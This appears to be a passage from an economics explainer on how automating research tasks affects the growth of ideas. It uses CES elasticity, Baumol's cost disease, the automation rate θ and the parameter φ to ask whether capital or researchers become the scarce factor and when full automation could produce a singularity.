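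This happens because the plentiful factor's relative price falls by a larger factor than its relative quantity rises. At σ = ½, a tenfold rise in effective capital per effective researcher lowers the relative price of effective capital a hundredfold, so the laboratory's spending on capital relative to researchers falls to a tenth of its previous level.

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often account for a falling share of GDP, while the share of slowly improving industries, such as many services, rises. Aghion and colleagues apply this observation, known as Baumol's cost disease, to tasks. As machines get better and cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that still improve slowly. A research laboratory could use machines for almost everything and still spend most of its money on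 the few people who choose which hypotheses to test.

Computers may already illustrate the effect. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Despite this growth, the share of US private business income paid to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They regard this as exactly what we should expect if the elasticity is below one. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers the whole economy rather than research. The share also depends on how many tasks computers perform, and wider use of computers may explain why it rose in the 1990s.

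We can infer σ from a change in factor shares only if we also know which input became cheaper. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the same fall in AI laboratories' wage share implies that capital and labor are substitutes if capital is measured as raw compute, but complements if it is measured as experiments at the scale of the largest models.

A factor's share of income can also help show whether it is becoming scarce. Trammell and Korinek consider natural resources, whose supply is fixed. If natural resources complement everything else, their share of income should rise towards one as machinery accumulates. That share is below 5% and not rising noticeably, so Trammell and Korinek conclude that natural resources are unlikely to halt growth in the foreseeable future. But a small share does not rule out a limit later. By the ceiling formula, an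 input with a 5% share and σ = ½ would still cap output at 20 times its current level.

### Can one elasticity cover many orders of magnitude?

A single value of σ may describe small changes in the mix of inputs well but very large ones badly. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while forecasts of automated research involve changes of many orders of magnitude. It adds that economists use the CES function more for its mathematical convenience than for its empirical support.

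In a laboratory with equal spending shares, doubling capital raises research by 39.7% if σ is 0.83, 40.5% if it is 0.9 and 41.4% if it is 1. These differences would be hard to detect in real data. Yet adding capital alone can raise research at most 32-fold if σ is 0.83 and 512-fold if it is 0.9, while the gain has no limit if σ is 1.

σ could itself change as one input becomes very plentiful. It might fall, because a laboratory would first replace people in the tasks where that is easy and be left with tasks where it is hard. It might also rise. Forethought offers the extreme example of AI workers so numerous that they could do the calculations of a neural network in their heads, replacing computational experiments with thought. It concedes that this would be infeasible in practice. The example also assumes that thinking uses no compute, which is untrue of AI workers that run on chips.

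A ceiling exists even if σ varies, as long as σ stays below some fixed value less than one when capital is very plentiful. Capital's share of spending then shrinks so fast that the total gain from more capital is finite, and research eventually grows at the same rate as CS. The height of the ceiling is much less certain, because it depends on σ at every ratio of capital to researchers along the way. We can therefore be more confident about which factor is scarce than about how much research can grow before the scarcity matters.

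Forethought also objects that existing estimates measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. But in the CES function, more capable researchers raise C, and if compute is the scarce factor, the ceiling is the same whether CS rises through numbers or ability. To raise the ceiling, smarter researchers would have to find ways to use less compute or make it more productive.

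### Why substitution is easier in the long run

New ways of working are also the main reason to expect a higher σ in the long run. *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) started from a conflict in the evidence. Estimates of σ between capital and labour were typically below one, though Jones found no single study especially compelling. But US growth had been steady for 125 years even though equipment kept getting cheaper relative to other goods, and in standard theory that combination requires σ to equal one.

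Jones resolved the conflict by treating production techniques as ideas. Each technique suits a particular mix of inputs and works much worse with any other, so substitution is difficult in the short run. If capital per worker keeps rising, people look for techniques that suit the new mix. A laboratory that suddenly received ten times as much compute might at first leave much of it idle, and later redesign its experiments to use it.

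The long-run σ depends on how easily people can find such techniques. Jones shows in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* that the long-run σ equals one if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few ideas are far better than the rest. Other distributions can give other values.

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, reach a similar conclusion without modelling the search for ideas. In their model, firms choose from a menu of technologies, some making better use of capital and others of labour. Switching is costly, as when a company moves its customer support from the telephone to the web. They prove that σ is always higher after firms have switched than before, provided that the best choice is not at either extreme of the menu. Whether σ reaches one depends on the menu. It does if a 1% gain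 in the efficiency of labour reduces the efficiency of capital by a percentage that is constant across the menu.

For automated research, the speed of this adjustment matters as much as its size. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI workers could reorganise research within days or weeks, making the short run almost irrelevant. That seems plausible for changes that need only thought. But finding a better research technique is itself research, so if testing it takes compute or human judgement, the scarce factor will slow the search too.

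A higher long-run elasticity between capital and researchers is also compatible with a low elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3 between tasks. When labour becomes expensive, firms in their model move some tasks from people to machines, so capital replaces labour more readily than one task replaces another. An estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is therefore an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

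The CES function can represent this movement of tasks either with a higher σ or by keeping the σ between tasks and letting automation change B and C. A model that did both would count the same automation twice.

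## Growth under continued automation when researchers are scarce

Automation changes the multipliers B and C in the research function F = [(BK)^ρ + (CS)^ρ]^(1/ρ). Aghion and colleagues derive these changes by holding the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, fixed below one and letting the automated share of tasks, β, rise. In their model, automation makes researchers more effective even if their skills don't improve, because the same people have fewer tasks to do.

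### Spreading capital and researchers over tasks

Machines can perform a fraction β of research tasks, and people perform the remaining 1−β. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one researcher does of any other task. All tasks are equally important, so a laboratory spreads each input evenly. Each automated task then gets K/β units of capital, and each remaining task gets S/(1−β) researchers. Combining the tasks with elasticity σ gives

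F = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(S/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The automated share appears twice in the first term. Outside the inner brackets, β counts the tasks that machines perform. Inside them, it divides the capital among those tasks. Multiplying the two together gives β^(1−ρ) K^ρ, and this equals (BK)^ρ if B is β raised to the power (1−ρ)/ρ. Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ, that power is −1/(1−σ). The same steps for researchers give C:

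B = β^(−1/(1−σ)) and C = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is below one, a rise in β therefore raises C and lowers B. Aghion and colleagues describe automation as labour-augmenting and capital-depleting, and call this surprising because one might expect automation to make capital more effective.

At σ = ½ the multipliers are B = 1/β² and C = 1/(1−β)². The terms are squared because automation changes both the number of tasks each factor does and the time each task takes. At this elasticity, the time a project takes is the sum of the times for its tasks, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with a machine stage and a human stage. Suppose the machines' share of tasks rises from one third to two thirds. People then have half as many tasks, with twice as many researchers on each, so each task takes half as long and the human part of the project takes a quarter of the time. Machines have twice as many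 tasks and half as much capital for each, so the machine part takes four times as long.

If σ were above one, tasks would be substitutes and the signs would reverse. A laboratory would gain more from using its capital on a wider range of tasks than it would lose by spreading that capital thinly.

Data on the US economy fit the case with σ below one. Jones and Tonetti calculate that between 1950 and 2023 the multiplier on labour in private business rose by 2.3% a year, while the multiplier on capital, B, fell by 1.0% a year. Machines did not get worse, so the fall in B makes sense if firms kept spreading capital over more tasks. These figures describe the production of goods and services, but the works discussed here do not include the same calculation for research.

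### When automation raises output

Automation speeds up the human part of research and slows down the machine part, so it can raise or lower total output. It raises output if

K/β > S/(1−β)

Researchers are scarce when an automated task gets more capital than a remaining task gets researchers. Automation then lets the laboratory use its plentiful capital on tasks that had been short of researchers. The condition for scarcity is the same whether tasks are complements or substitutes.

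The table shows a laboratory with 100 units of capital and 10 researchers, at σ = ½.

| Automated share, β | Capital per automated task | Researchers per remaining task | BK | CS | Research output, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 36 |
| 75% | 133 | 40 | 178 | 160 | 84 |
| 90% | 111 | 100 | 123 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 95% | 105 | 200 | 111 | 4,000 | 108 |

Output is highest when β is about 91%, where every task gets 110 units of input whether a person or a machine performs it. Beyond that point, machines are spread more thinly than people, so further automation lowers output. A sensible laboratory would then leave some tasks to people even though machines could do them.

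Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, states the condition in terms of money, so that a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a researcher would. A laboratory may therefore use a machine that is slower or less accurate than a person if it is cheap enough, and may not use an AI system that outperforms every researcher if it costs too much to run.

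Jones and Tonetti also conclude that if firms automate each task when machines and people cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. In the table, this is the range around 91%, where a small change in β hardly affects output. Aghion and colleagues instead consider the case where capital is plentiful and people do the remaining tasks only because suitable technology is lacking. Each newly automated task then raises output at once.

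### A one-time rise in automation

Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks, which people previously did alone, and automation then stops. At σ = ½, C rises from 1 to 4, so the same researchers are as effective as four times their number. As capital accumulates, F approaches CS, the limit derived earlier, and the flow of ideas becomes

Ȧ = A^φ CS

When φ is below one, quadrupling C has the same long-run effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. It multiplies the stock of ideas by 4^(1/(1−φ)) and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. This factor is about 1.6 at φ = −2 and 16 at φ = 0.5.

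If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and φ is −2, ideas grow by 0.33% a year before the change and by at most 1.33% just after it. Half of this increase disappears within about 22 years. The initial jump may be much smaller than fourfold, because the laboratory needs enough capital for the tasks it has just automated. In the table above, automating half of the remaining tasks raises CS from 40 to 160, but output rises only from 36 to 84. The rest of the gain comes as the laboratory acquires more machines.

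In Romer's model, where φ is one, quadrupling C would instead quadruple the growth rate permanently.

A one-time rise in automation would also raise the long-run growth rate of ideas if σ were one, because capital would have a permanently larger weight in research and capital grows faster when there are more ideas. For example, if φ is −2 and the population grows by 1% a year, a rise in β from a quarter to a half would raise the long-run growth rate of ideas from 0.36% to 0.40% a year.

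### How much a single field can gain

Benjamin Jones reduces the effect of AI on a field, such as cancer research or chip design, to three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. He writes the parameter for these bottlenecks as θ, which is ρ in the notation used here.

He considers a laboratory with a fixed budget that can hire researchers and buy machines at given prices. Let s be the researchers' initial share of spending and h the fraction of their tasks that they keep. If machines become infinitely productive at everything else, research output rises by a factor of

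maximum gain = (hs)^(−1/(1−σ))

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in official US and OECD statistics, so he sets s to two thirds. The table uses his examples at σ = ½. Its last column shows the eventual gain in the stock of ideas that corresponds to each immediate gain, assuming φ = −2 and an otherwise unchanged path for the research budget.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Immediate gain in research output | Eventual gain in the stock of ideas |
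|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44-fold | 1.13-fold |
| All tasks machines already do | 2.25-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Those, and 25% of the tasks people do | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Those, and 90% of the tasks people do | 225-fold | 6-fold |

The first row accounts for the fact that much research equipment is not AI. Laboratories also pay for buildings, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, and better AI does not make a centrifuge spin faster. The values in the last column are much lower than those beside them because of φ. Benjamin Jones makes the same point more generally about outcomes that improve by a percentage each year, such as chip density or income per person. If φ is below one, a burst of AI progress has a larger effect on these outcomes at first than in the long run.

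The gain in the second row exceeds the 1.5-fold maximum that the previous section's ceiling formula gives when researchers receive two thirds of spending and σ is ½, because that formula holds the number of researchers fixed. Here, the laboratory no longer spends a third of its budget on machines, so it hires 50% more researchers, and the total gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold. One laboratory can do this, but all laboratories together can do it only if enough additional people are able and willing to become researchers, so 1.5-fold is the better guide for the economy as a whole.

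The number of tasks that AI can perform usually matters more than how well it performs them. Benjamin Jones asks what it would take to make research ten times as fast if machines initially do half the tasks. If AI takes over 60% of people's tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only ten times as productive. If it takes over less than about half, no increase in machine productivity is enough.

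Benjamin Jones applies this result to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about. If more than half of the tasks people do in a field could not be done on a computer, millions of such AI researchers would not speed up the field tenfold. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics, which need many experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important step of drug design enormously faster without speeding up the whole process much.

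All of these numbers depend on σ. As evidence for σ = ½, Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated research functions of this type for hundreds of fields in science and technology. Inputs were complements in every field, and the median estimate of ρ was about −1, which corresponds to σ = ½. But the study measured how people's contributions combine in a team, and machines and people may combine differently. Jones suggests that researchers test this by experimentally varying the inputs to AI benchmark tasks.

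### Continued automation

Now suppose that automation never stops. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do:

β̇ = θ(1−β)

The human share, 1−β, therefore shrinks at the rate θ. Since C is that share raised to the power −1/(1−σ), its growth rate is −1/(1−σ) times −θ:

g_C = θ/(1−σ)

Meanwhile, β approaches one, so B approaches one as well and stops changing. If effective capital outgrows effective researchers, F approaches CS. Effective researchers then take the place of S in the long-run growth formula derived earlier, and g_C + g_S takes the place of g_S:

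g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

Effective research input can now grow faster than the number of researchers, indefinitely.

Suppose θ is 1%, σ is 0.5, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Then C grows by 0.01/0.5, or 2% a year, and effective researchers grow by 3%. Ideas eventually grow by 0.03/0.5, or 6% a year, compared with 2% without automation. If growth starts at 2% and researchers are already the scarce factor, it takes about 46 years to reach 4%.

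The formula rests on several premises:

- Research tasks are complements, and φ is below one.
- The set of tasks stays the same, and all tasks are equally important.
- Machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, forever, and never take over the last one.
- Researchers can move to any remaining task, and twice as many of them do twice as much of it.
- Effective capital grows faster than effective researchers.

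The comparison between 6% and 2% also needs care because research automation is not new. Laboratories have used calculators, computers and sequencing machines for decades, and Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest step in 200 years of automation. Past growth may therefore already include some g_C. Suppose ideas grew by 2% a year while the number of researchers grew by 1%, and θ was already 0.25%. Then C grew by 0.5% a year, which implies that φ is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. If θ stayed at 0.25%, ideas would keep growing by 2% a year. Raising θ to 1% would increase growth to 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Someone who overlooked the earlier automation would infer a φ of 0.5 and predict 6%.

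### How a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth

With continued automation, ideas can keep growing exponentially even if the number of researchers stays the same. If g_S is zero in the example above, ideas still grow by 0.02/0.5, or 4% a year.

Imagine 1,000 researchers and 1,000 tasks, with one person on each task. If θ is 1%, people still do 500 tasks after 69 years, with two researchers on each. After another 69 years they do 250, with four on each. Nobody has become more capable, but each remaining task gets done faster and faster, and fewer slow human tasks hold up the rest of the research.

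These two effects add up to g_C, which can be written as

g_C = θ + θσ/(1−σ)

The first term comes from having more researchers per task, and the second from having fewer human tasks. At σ = ½ they are equal. As σ approaches zero, research proceeds only as fast as its slowest task, and the second term disappears.

The first term depends on the strong assumption that two researchers always do twice as much of a task as one. People who crowd into the same few tasks may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the staff on a task raised its output by only 41%, as with the value λ = ½ in the introduction, the first term would be half as large, and growth in the number of researchers would count for half as much. Effective research input would then grow by 2% a year instead of 3%, and ideas by 4% instead of 6%. Some tasks, such as the final decision about which project to fund, may not benefit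 from additional people at all.

The example with 1,000 tasks ends after about 690 years, when all 1,000 researchers work on the last task. If machines take over that task, β reaches one, and people no longer limit research. If they never do, C stops at a million times its initial value, and automation has produced a level effect but no permanent growth effect. Aghion and colleagues avoid this ending by assuming infinitely many tasks, each infinitely small, so that people always have tasks left to hand over to machines. This assumption is a reasonable approximation while many tasks remain, but it cannot show what happens when only the last few are left.

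### Whether automation can keep its pace

Aghion and colleagues assume that θ is constant without explaining why. In slides on the model, they acknowledge that automation proceeds at "just the right rate". They ask whether it can replace population growth and answer "Maybe!", but they also ask whether automation itself might need a growing population. Someone has to find out how to automate each task, and if that work gets harder, a fixed number of people cannot keep θ constant. This is the same argument that semi-endogenous growth theory applies to ideas in general.

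A constant θ allows for automation becoming somewhat harder over time. In the example, machines take over about ten tasks in the first year but only about five a year once 500 remain. If they took over ten tasks every year, θ would rise, and no human tasks would remain after a century.

The best available evidence on whether θ is steady comes from Jones and Tonetti. They estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These figures imply that θ was about 1.6% a year in the first period, 1.9% in the second and 1.7% in the third. In computer and electronics manufacturing, they find that θ has averaged 4.2% a year since 1987. At their preferred σ of 0.3, C would grow by 2.4% a year if θ were 1.7%, and by 6% a year if θ were 4.2%.

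So θ has been nearly constant for seven decades, at least on this measure. But Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used an AI model to list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate when machines took them over. The data cover the production of goods and services, and the automation of research may have followed a different path. We also can't tell from the data whether the final tasks will be harder to automate, because people still do about a fifth of the tasks on the list.

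If θ declines, the result depends on how far and how fast it falls. The following cases use the earlier values of σ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and 1% annual growth in the number of researchers.

| Path of θ, starting at 1% a year | What happens to C | Long-run growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Grows by 2% a year | 6% |
| Falls to 0.5% and stays there | Grows by 1% a year | 4% |
| Halves after 100 years, and again after another 200 | Grows without limit, but ever more slowly | 2% |
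| Shrinks by 2% of its value each year | Levels off at 2.7 times its initial value | 2% |

In the third case, θ also keeps falling, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The human share of tasks still approaches zero, yet automation has no lasting effect on the growth rate. Permanently faster growth therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking at a constant percentage rate, and near-complete automation alone is not enough. In the fourth case, people permanently keep about 61% of the tasks they had at the start, and the stock of ideas ends up about seven times as large as it would have been without the automation. If automation stopped suddenly after growth had reached 6%, half of the additional growth would disappear in about 29 years.

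The largest gains come from automating the last tasks. At σ = ½, automating the first 50% of tasks multiplies C by 4. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by another 25, and going from 90% to 99% by another 100. Charles Jones likewise argues that faster economic growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that limit output, which delays the large gains.

Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines can never perform 5% of tasks. Their examples from the wider economy include running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia at night. Research may have equivalents, such as winning the trust of patients in a trial. If people permanently kept 5% of research tasks, C could rise to at most 400 at σ = ½, compared with 1 when people did everything. With φ at −2, the stock of ideas would end up about seven times as large as with no automation, and its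 growth would return to the rate set by the number of researchers.

The order in which machines take over tasks could instead make C grow faster than θ/(1−σ). Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Jones and Tonetti infer that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour first. Each newly automated task would then free more people than automating the average remaining task would. θ could still fall, because the remaining tasks could be very difficult to automate.

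### New tasks and different projects

The model also has a fixed list of tasks, but new technology often creates work for people. Benjamin Jones reports the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still perform a large share of the field's important tasks. People may have to design experiments for new instruments, check the results and interpret data that nobody could collect before.

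Even a few new tasks can remove automation's effect on growth. Suppose θ is 1%, and each year new tasks that only people can do replace 0.1% of all existing tasks. The human share then stops falling at 0.1/(1+0.1), or about 9%, because at that point people gain new tasks as fast as they lose old ones. At σ = ½, C levels off at 121, and the growth of ideas returns to g_S/(1−φ). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Aghion and colleagues build on, use a similar balance between new and automated tasks to explain why past automation did not keep raising economic growth.

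Jones and Tonetti choose not to add new tasks to their model. When tasks are complements, each additional one is another possible bottleneck and could lower output, so it is hard to explain why anyone would adopt it. They prefer to treat innovations as new procedures for old tasks. A satellite-guided tractor, for example, is a new way to till the soil, which farmers have always done. One could likewise treat gene sequencing as a new procedure for the old task of collecting data. This approach is coherent, but it means that their estimates of θ cannot show whether new tasks are appearing. For the car industry, they asked the AI model only for tasks that people already performed in 1950.

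Automation may also change what researchers choose to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models inventors who combine existing ideas. In the model, AI initially leads them to combine ideas that are far apart, which is more profitable when it succeeds. But each discovery also opens opportunities for later researchers, and this, together with competition, can push research back towards safer combinations of similar ideas. In the paper's simulations, automation beyond a certain level therefore slows the growth of knowledge. The result depends on the functional forms chosen, but it shows that more effective researchers need not produce more ideas if their incentives change. Aghion and colleagues mention a related risk. If some steps of innovation still need people, AI could make it easier for competitors to take over an inventor's market, which would discourage investment in research and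 could slow or even end growth.

### Capital has to outgrow effective researchers

The formula for g_A holds only if BK grows faster than CS. Since B approaches one, this eventually requires

g_K > g_C + g_S

In the example with 6% growth, effective researchers grow by 3% a year. Capital grows at the same rate as output, 6% + 1% = 7%. This is 4 percentage points faster than effective researchers, so researchers remain the scarce factor. Their share of research spending approaches 100% even as their share of tasks approaches zero. Machines that improved over time would raise B and make the condition easier to meet.

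If researchers are a constant share of the population, both g_K and g_S include population growth, so the condition simplifies to g_A > g_C. Any φ between zero and one satisfies it, because each percentage point of growth in effective research then adds at least one point to the growth of ideas. The condition can fail if φ is negative. With φ = −2 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula would give 1% growth in ideas while C grew by 2%, so capital would fall behind and become the scarce factor.

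## When capital becomes the scarce factor, and what full automation changes

Researchers remain the scarce factor only if capital per researcher eventually grows faster than C, the multiplier that automation raises. Otherwise capital becomes scarce. Aghion and colleagues state this condition in a footnote, and their equations imply when it fails and how fast ideas then grow.

### How fast automation can go before capital falls behind

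Suppose the population and the number of researchers both grow at rate n. Capital per researcher then grows at g_A in the long run, so researchers stay scarce if g_A exceeds g_C. When researchers are scarce, ideas grow at (g_C + n)/(1−φ), so the condition is

(g_C + n)/(1−φ) > g_C

Multiplying both sides by 1−φ and cancelling g_C leaves

n + φg_C > 0

If φ is above zero, this condition always holds, and researchers stay scarce at any constant rate of automation. If φ is below zero, it fails once g_C exceeds n/|φ|.

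When capital is scarce, research output F grows at the same rate as K, and ideas grow at g_K/(1−φ). Replacing g_K with g_A + n, the growth rate of output, and solving for g_A gives

g_A = n/|φ|

When φ is negative, the long-run growth rate of ideas is therefore the smaller of (g_C + n)/(1−φ) and n/|φ|. The second expression does not depend on C, so beyond a certain speed, faster automation no longer raises long-run growth.

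The previous section's example had φ = −2, n = 1% and g_C = 2%. The formula for scarce researchers gave 1% growth in ideas, which is too slow for capital to keep up. Ideas instead grow at 1%/2, or 0.5%, and capital grows at 1.5%. The table shows other speeds of automation at σ = ½. In that case, g_C is twice θ, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

| θ | g_C | Formula for scarce researchers | Formula for scarce capital | Long-run growth of ideas | Scarce factor |
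|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 0.33% | Researchers |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | Researchers |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Neither |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Capital |
| 4% | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Capital |

The switch to scarce capital can take a long time. Suppose θ rises from zero to 1% when ideas are growing by 0.33% a year and effective capital is ten times effective researchers. The growth rate of ideas then rises for about 150 years, to roughly 0.85%, before falling towards 0.5%. For several generations, researchers would appear to be the scarce factor.

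At φ = −2, the threshold for θ is 0.25% a year, far below the roughly 1.7% estimated for US private business. If research automation proceeds at a similar pace, capital will be the scarce factor in the long run. With φ = −0.2, the threshold would be 2.5%, and researchers would remain the scarce factor at θ = 1.7%. So which factor is scarce depends on how negative φ is as well as on its sign.

It also depends on λ, which these formulas set to one. With any other λ, the result depends on the return to research, r = λ/(1−φ). If r is below one, the two limits become r(g_C + n) and nr/(1−r), and if r is one or more, researchers always stay scarce as long as the population grows. For the US economy r is about one third, so the limit set by capital is n/2 for any λ. Trammell and Korinek also report an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for the lower average talent of a growing research workforce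 and find that r is about three fifths. The limit is then 1.5n, three times as high.

### When people go back to tasks that machines can do

If the range of tasks machines can perform grows faster than the capital stock, capital per automated task eventually falls below researchers per remaining task. Laboratories then do better to move some researchers back to tasks that machines could do. Trammell and Korinek, citing Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, report that people and machines become perfect substitutes at the margin at that point.

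The previous section's laboratory had 100 units of capital and 10 researchers, and its output peaked at 110, the sum of the two. Making more tasks automatable does not raise output further, because the laboratory has no spare machines to do them.

The long-run growth rate does not change either. Research output now equals K + S. With φ = −2 and n = 1%, capital grows by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. Capital eventually makes up almost all of research output, so ideas still grow by 0.5% a year. In this economy, people return to automatable tasks only if θ stays above 0.5%. If θ is between 0.25% and 0.5%, capital is scarce, but each remaining human task still gets less input than each automated one.

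### Cheaper machines

The limit n/|φ| assumes that a unit of output always buys the same amount of capital. If capital goods become cheaper relative to other goods, capital can grow faster than output. If their relative price falls by 1% a year, the limit in the example rises from 1%/2, or 0.5%, to (1% + 1%)/2, or 1%. This equals the growth rate when researchers are scarce, so if the price falls any faster, researchers become the scarce factor again.

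The decline has been much faster for chips. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Part of this growth comes from higher spending, which cannot outpace output forever. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so it could rise only about fifty-fold, or fewer than six doublings, even if it took up the entire economy. The rest of the growth has to come from better and cheaper chips, which require research.

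Cheap chips also do not make all research capital cheap. If experiments need microscopes and buildings as well as computers, and these are complements, whichever grows most slowly will limit how much the others can contribute.

A permanent rise in the invested share of output, i, raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate, n/|φ|, which does not depend on i. With φ = −2, doubling i eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 41%. In a 2023 review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, the economist Seth Benzell objects to holding this share constant. He argues that automation can reduce saving by moving income from young workers, who save, to retired people, who spend. In the present model, a one-time fall in the share would lower the path of ideas without changing their long-run growth rate, but a share that kept falling would slow growth.

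### Full automation of research

Now suppose that machines perform every research task and everyone works in goods production. The automated share, β, is then exactly one, and the equations are

Ȧ = A^φ K and K̇ = iAL − δK

Researchers have disappeared from the first equation. Research can now grow as fast as the economy builds machines.

A shortcut shows why this matters. With a constant population, output is proportional to A. If capital were also proportional to A, we could replace K with A and choose units so that

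Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

Full automation thus adds one to the exponent on ideas, because a larger stock of ideas, A, also increases the number of research machines. The growth rate of ideas is A^φ. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises as ideas accumulate, and A becomes infinite after 1/(φg_0) years, where g_0 is the initial growth rate. With φ = ½ and initial growth of 2%, that takes 100 years.

The table uses this shortcut to compare full automation with a fixed number of researchers working without automation. Growth starts at 2% in every case.

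| φ | Fixed researchers: years to first doubling, then to second | Full automation: years to first doubling, then to second | Long run under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41, then 59 | 29, then 21 | Singularity after 100 years |
| 0 | 50, then 100 | 35, then 35 | Constant growth of 2% |
| −2 | 117, then 933 | 75, then 300 | Growth fades towards zero |

Capital does not in fact stay proportional to ideas, so Aghion and colleagues prove the result for the full pair of equations. If machines do not wear out, the growth rates are

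g_A = K/A^(1−φ) and g_K = iLA/K

Suppose φ is positive and ideas and capital grow at the same rate. The ratio A/K is then constant, which keeps g_K constant, but g_A rises at the rate φg_A. Ideas therefore pull ahead of capital. Multiplying the two growth rates together cancels K and leaves

g_A × g_K = iLA^φ

Since g_A is the larger of the two, its square exceeds iLA^φ, so g_A exceeds √(iL) · A^(φ/2). The growth rate of ideas therefore rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, which makes A infinite in finite time, as in the shortcut.

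At φ = 0, the product of the growth rates of ideas and capital is iL. With a constant population, both rates settle at the square root of iL, so quadrupling the workforce would permanently double the growth rate. If the population keeps growing, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion and call a singularity Type II.

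When φ is negative and the population is constant, growth slows toward zero even if machines do all the research. At φ = −2, the stock of ideas eventually grows in proportion to the square root of time, compared with the cube root for a fixed number of researchers. After eight times as many years, the stock is 2.8 times as large with full automation and twice as large without it.

If the population grows at rate n, ideas grow at rate n/|φ| in the long run, the same as when capital is scarce under partial automation. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with r = 1/3, fully automating research raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2. They conclude that automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth if the population were constant.

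Ideas can grow at a modest rate in the long run even after a large burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. Ten more doublings at the recent pace would take a little over eight years and increase that number a thousandfold. At φ = −2, a thousandfold rise in research input eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by ten, before counting the extra capital that higher output would pay for.

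Such a burst also ends unless research capital keeps growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares growth in the number of automated researchers to population growth in a semi-endogenous model. AI that can do every research task but runs on a fixed stock of effective compute is like a fixed population of researchers and cannot sustain exponential growth if φ is below one.

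### Would φ be the same for machines?

Estimates of φ are based on data about human research, and the reasons for a low φ may not all apply to machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two such reasons. If discoveries get harder because each researcher has to learn more before reaching the frontier, an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might largely avoid the problem. If the easiest discoveries are gone, AI faces the same difficulty as people, because it may be better at finding ideas but would not change which ones are left to find.

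Trammell and Korinek add two reasons why automated research might have higher returns. First, Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl suggest that ideas may get harder to find partly because people cannot consider large combinations of existing ideas at once, a limit that larger AI models could relax. Second, extra human research effort has to come from separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into larger, well-integrated systems, which could raise λ.

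These arguments make φ = −2 a weak basis for ruling out a singularity, but they do not show that r exceeds one for automated research. Returns vary widely between fields. In chip design, φ is about 0.8, far above the economy-wide value, so a feedback loop confined to that field could be explosive if its research needed no other inputs.

### Approaching full automation and reaching it

When φ is positive, automating nearly all research tasks has a very different effect from automating all of them. In the earlier example with 6% growth, φ and σ are both ½. Ideas in that example still grow by 6% a year when people perform only one in a thousand of their original tasks, because research can never go faster than people complete those tasks. If machines took over the remaining tasks too, growth would accelerate to a singularity.

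When φ is negative, most of this difference disappears. As long as automation is fast enough to make capital scarce, approaching full automation and reaching it give the same long-run growth rate, n/|φ|.

The contrast for positive φ also assumes that θ stays constant. Philip Trammell, in his review, criticizes the chapter by Aghion and colleagues for treating research automation as exogenous, since automation presumably results from technology. He adds that growth can be explosive for some parameter values if better technology increases automation.

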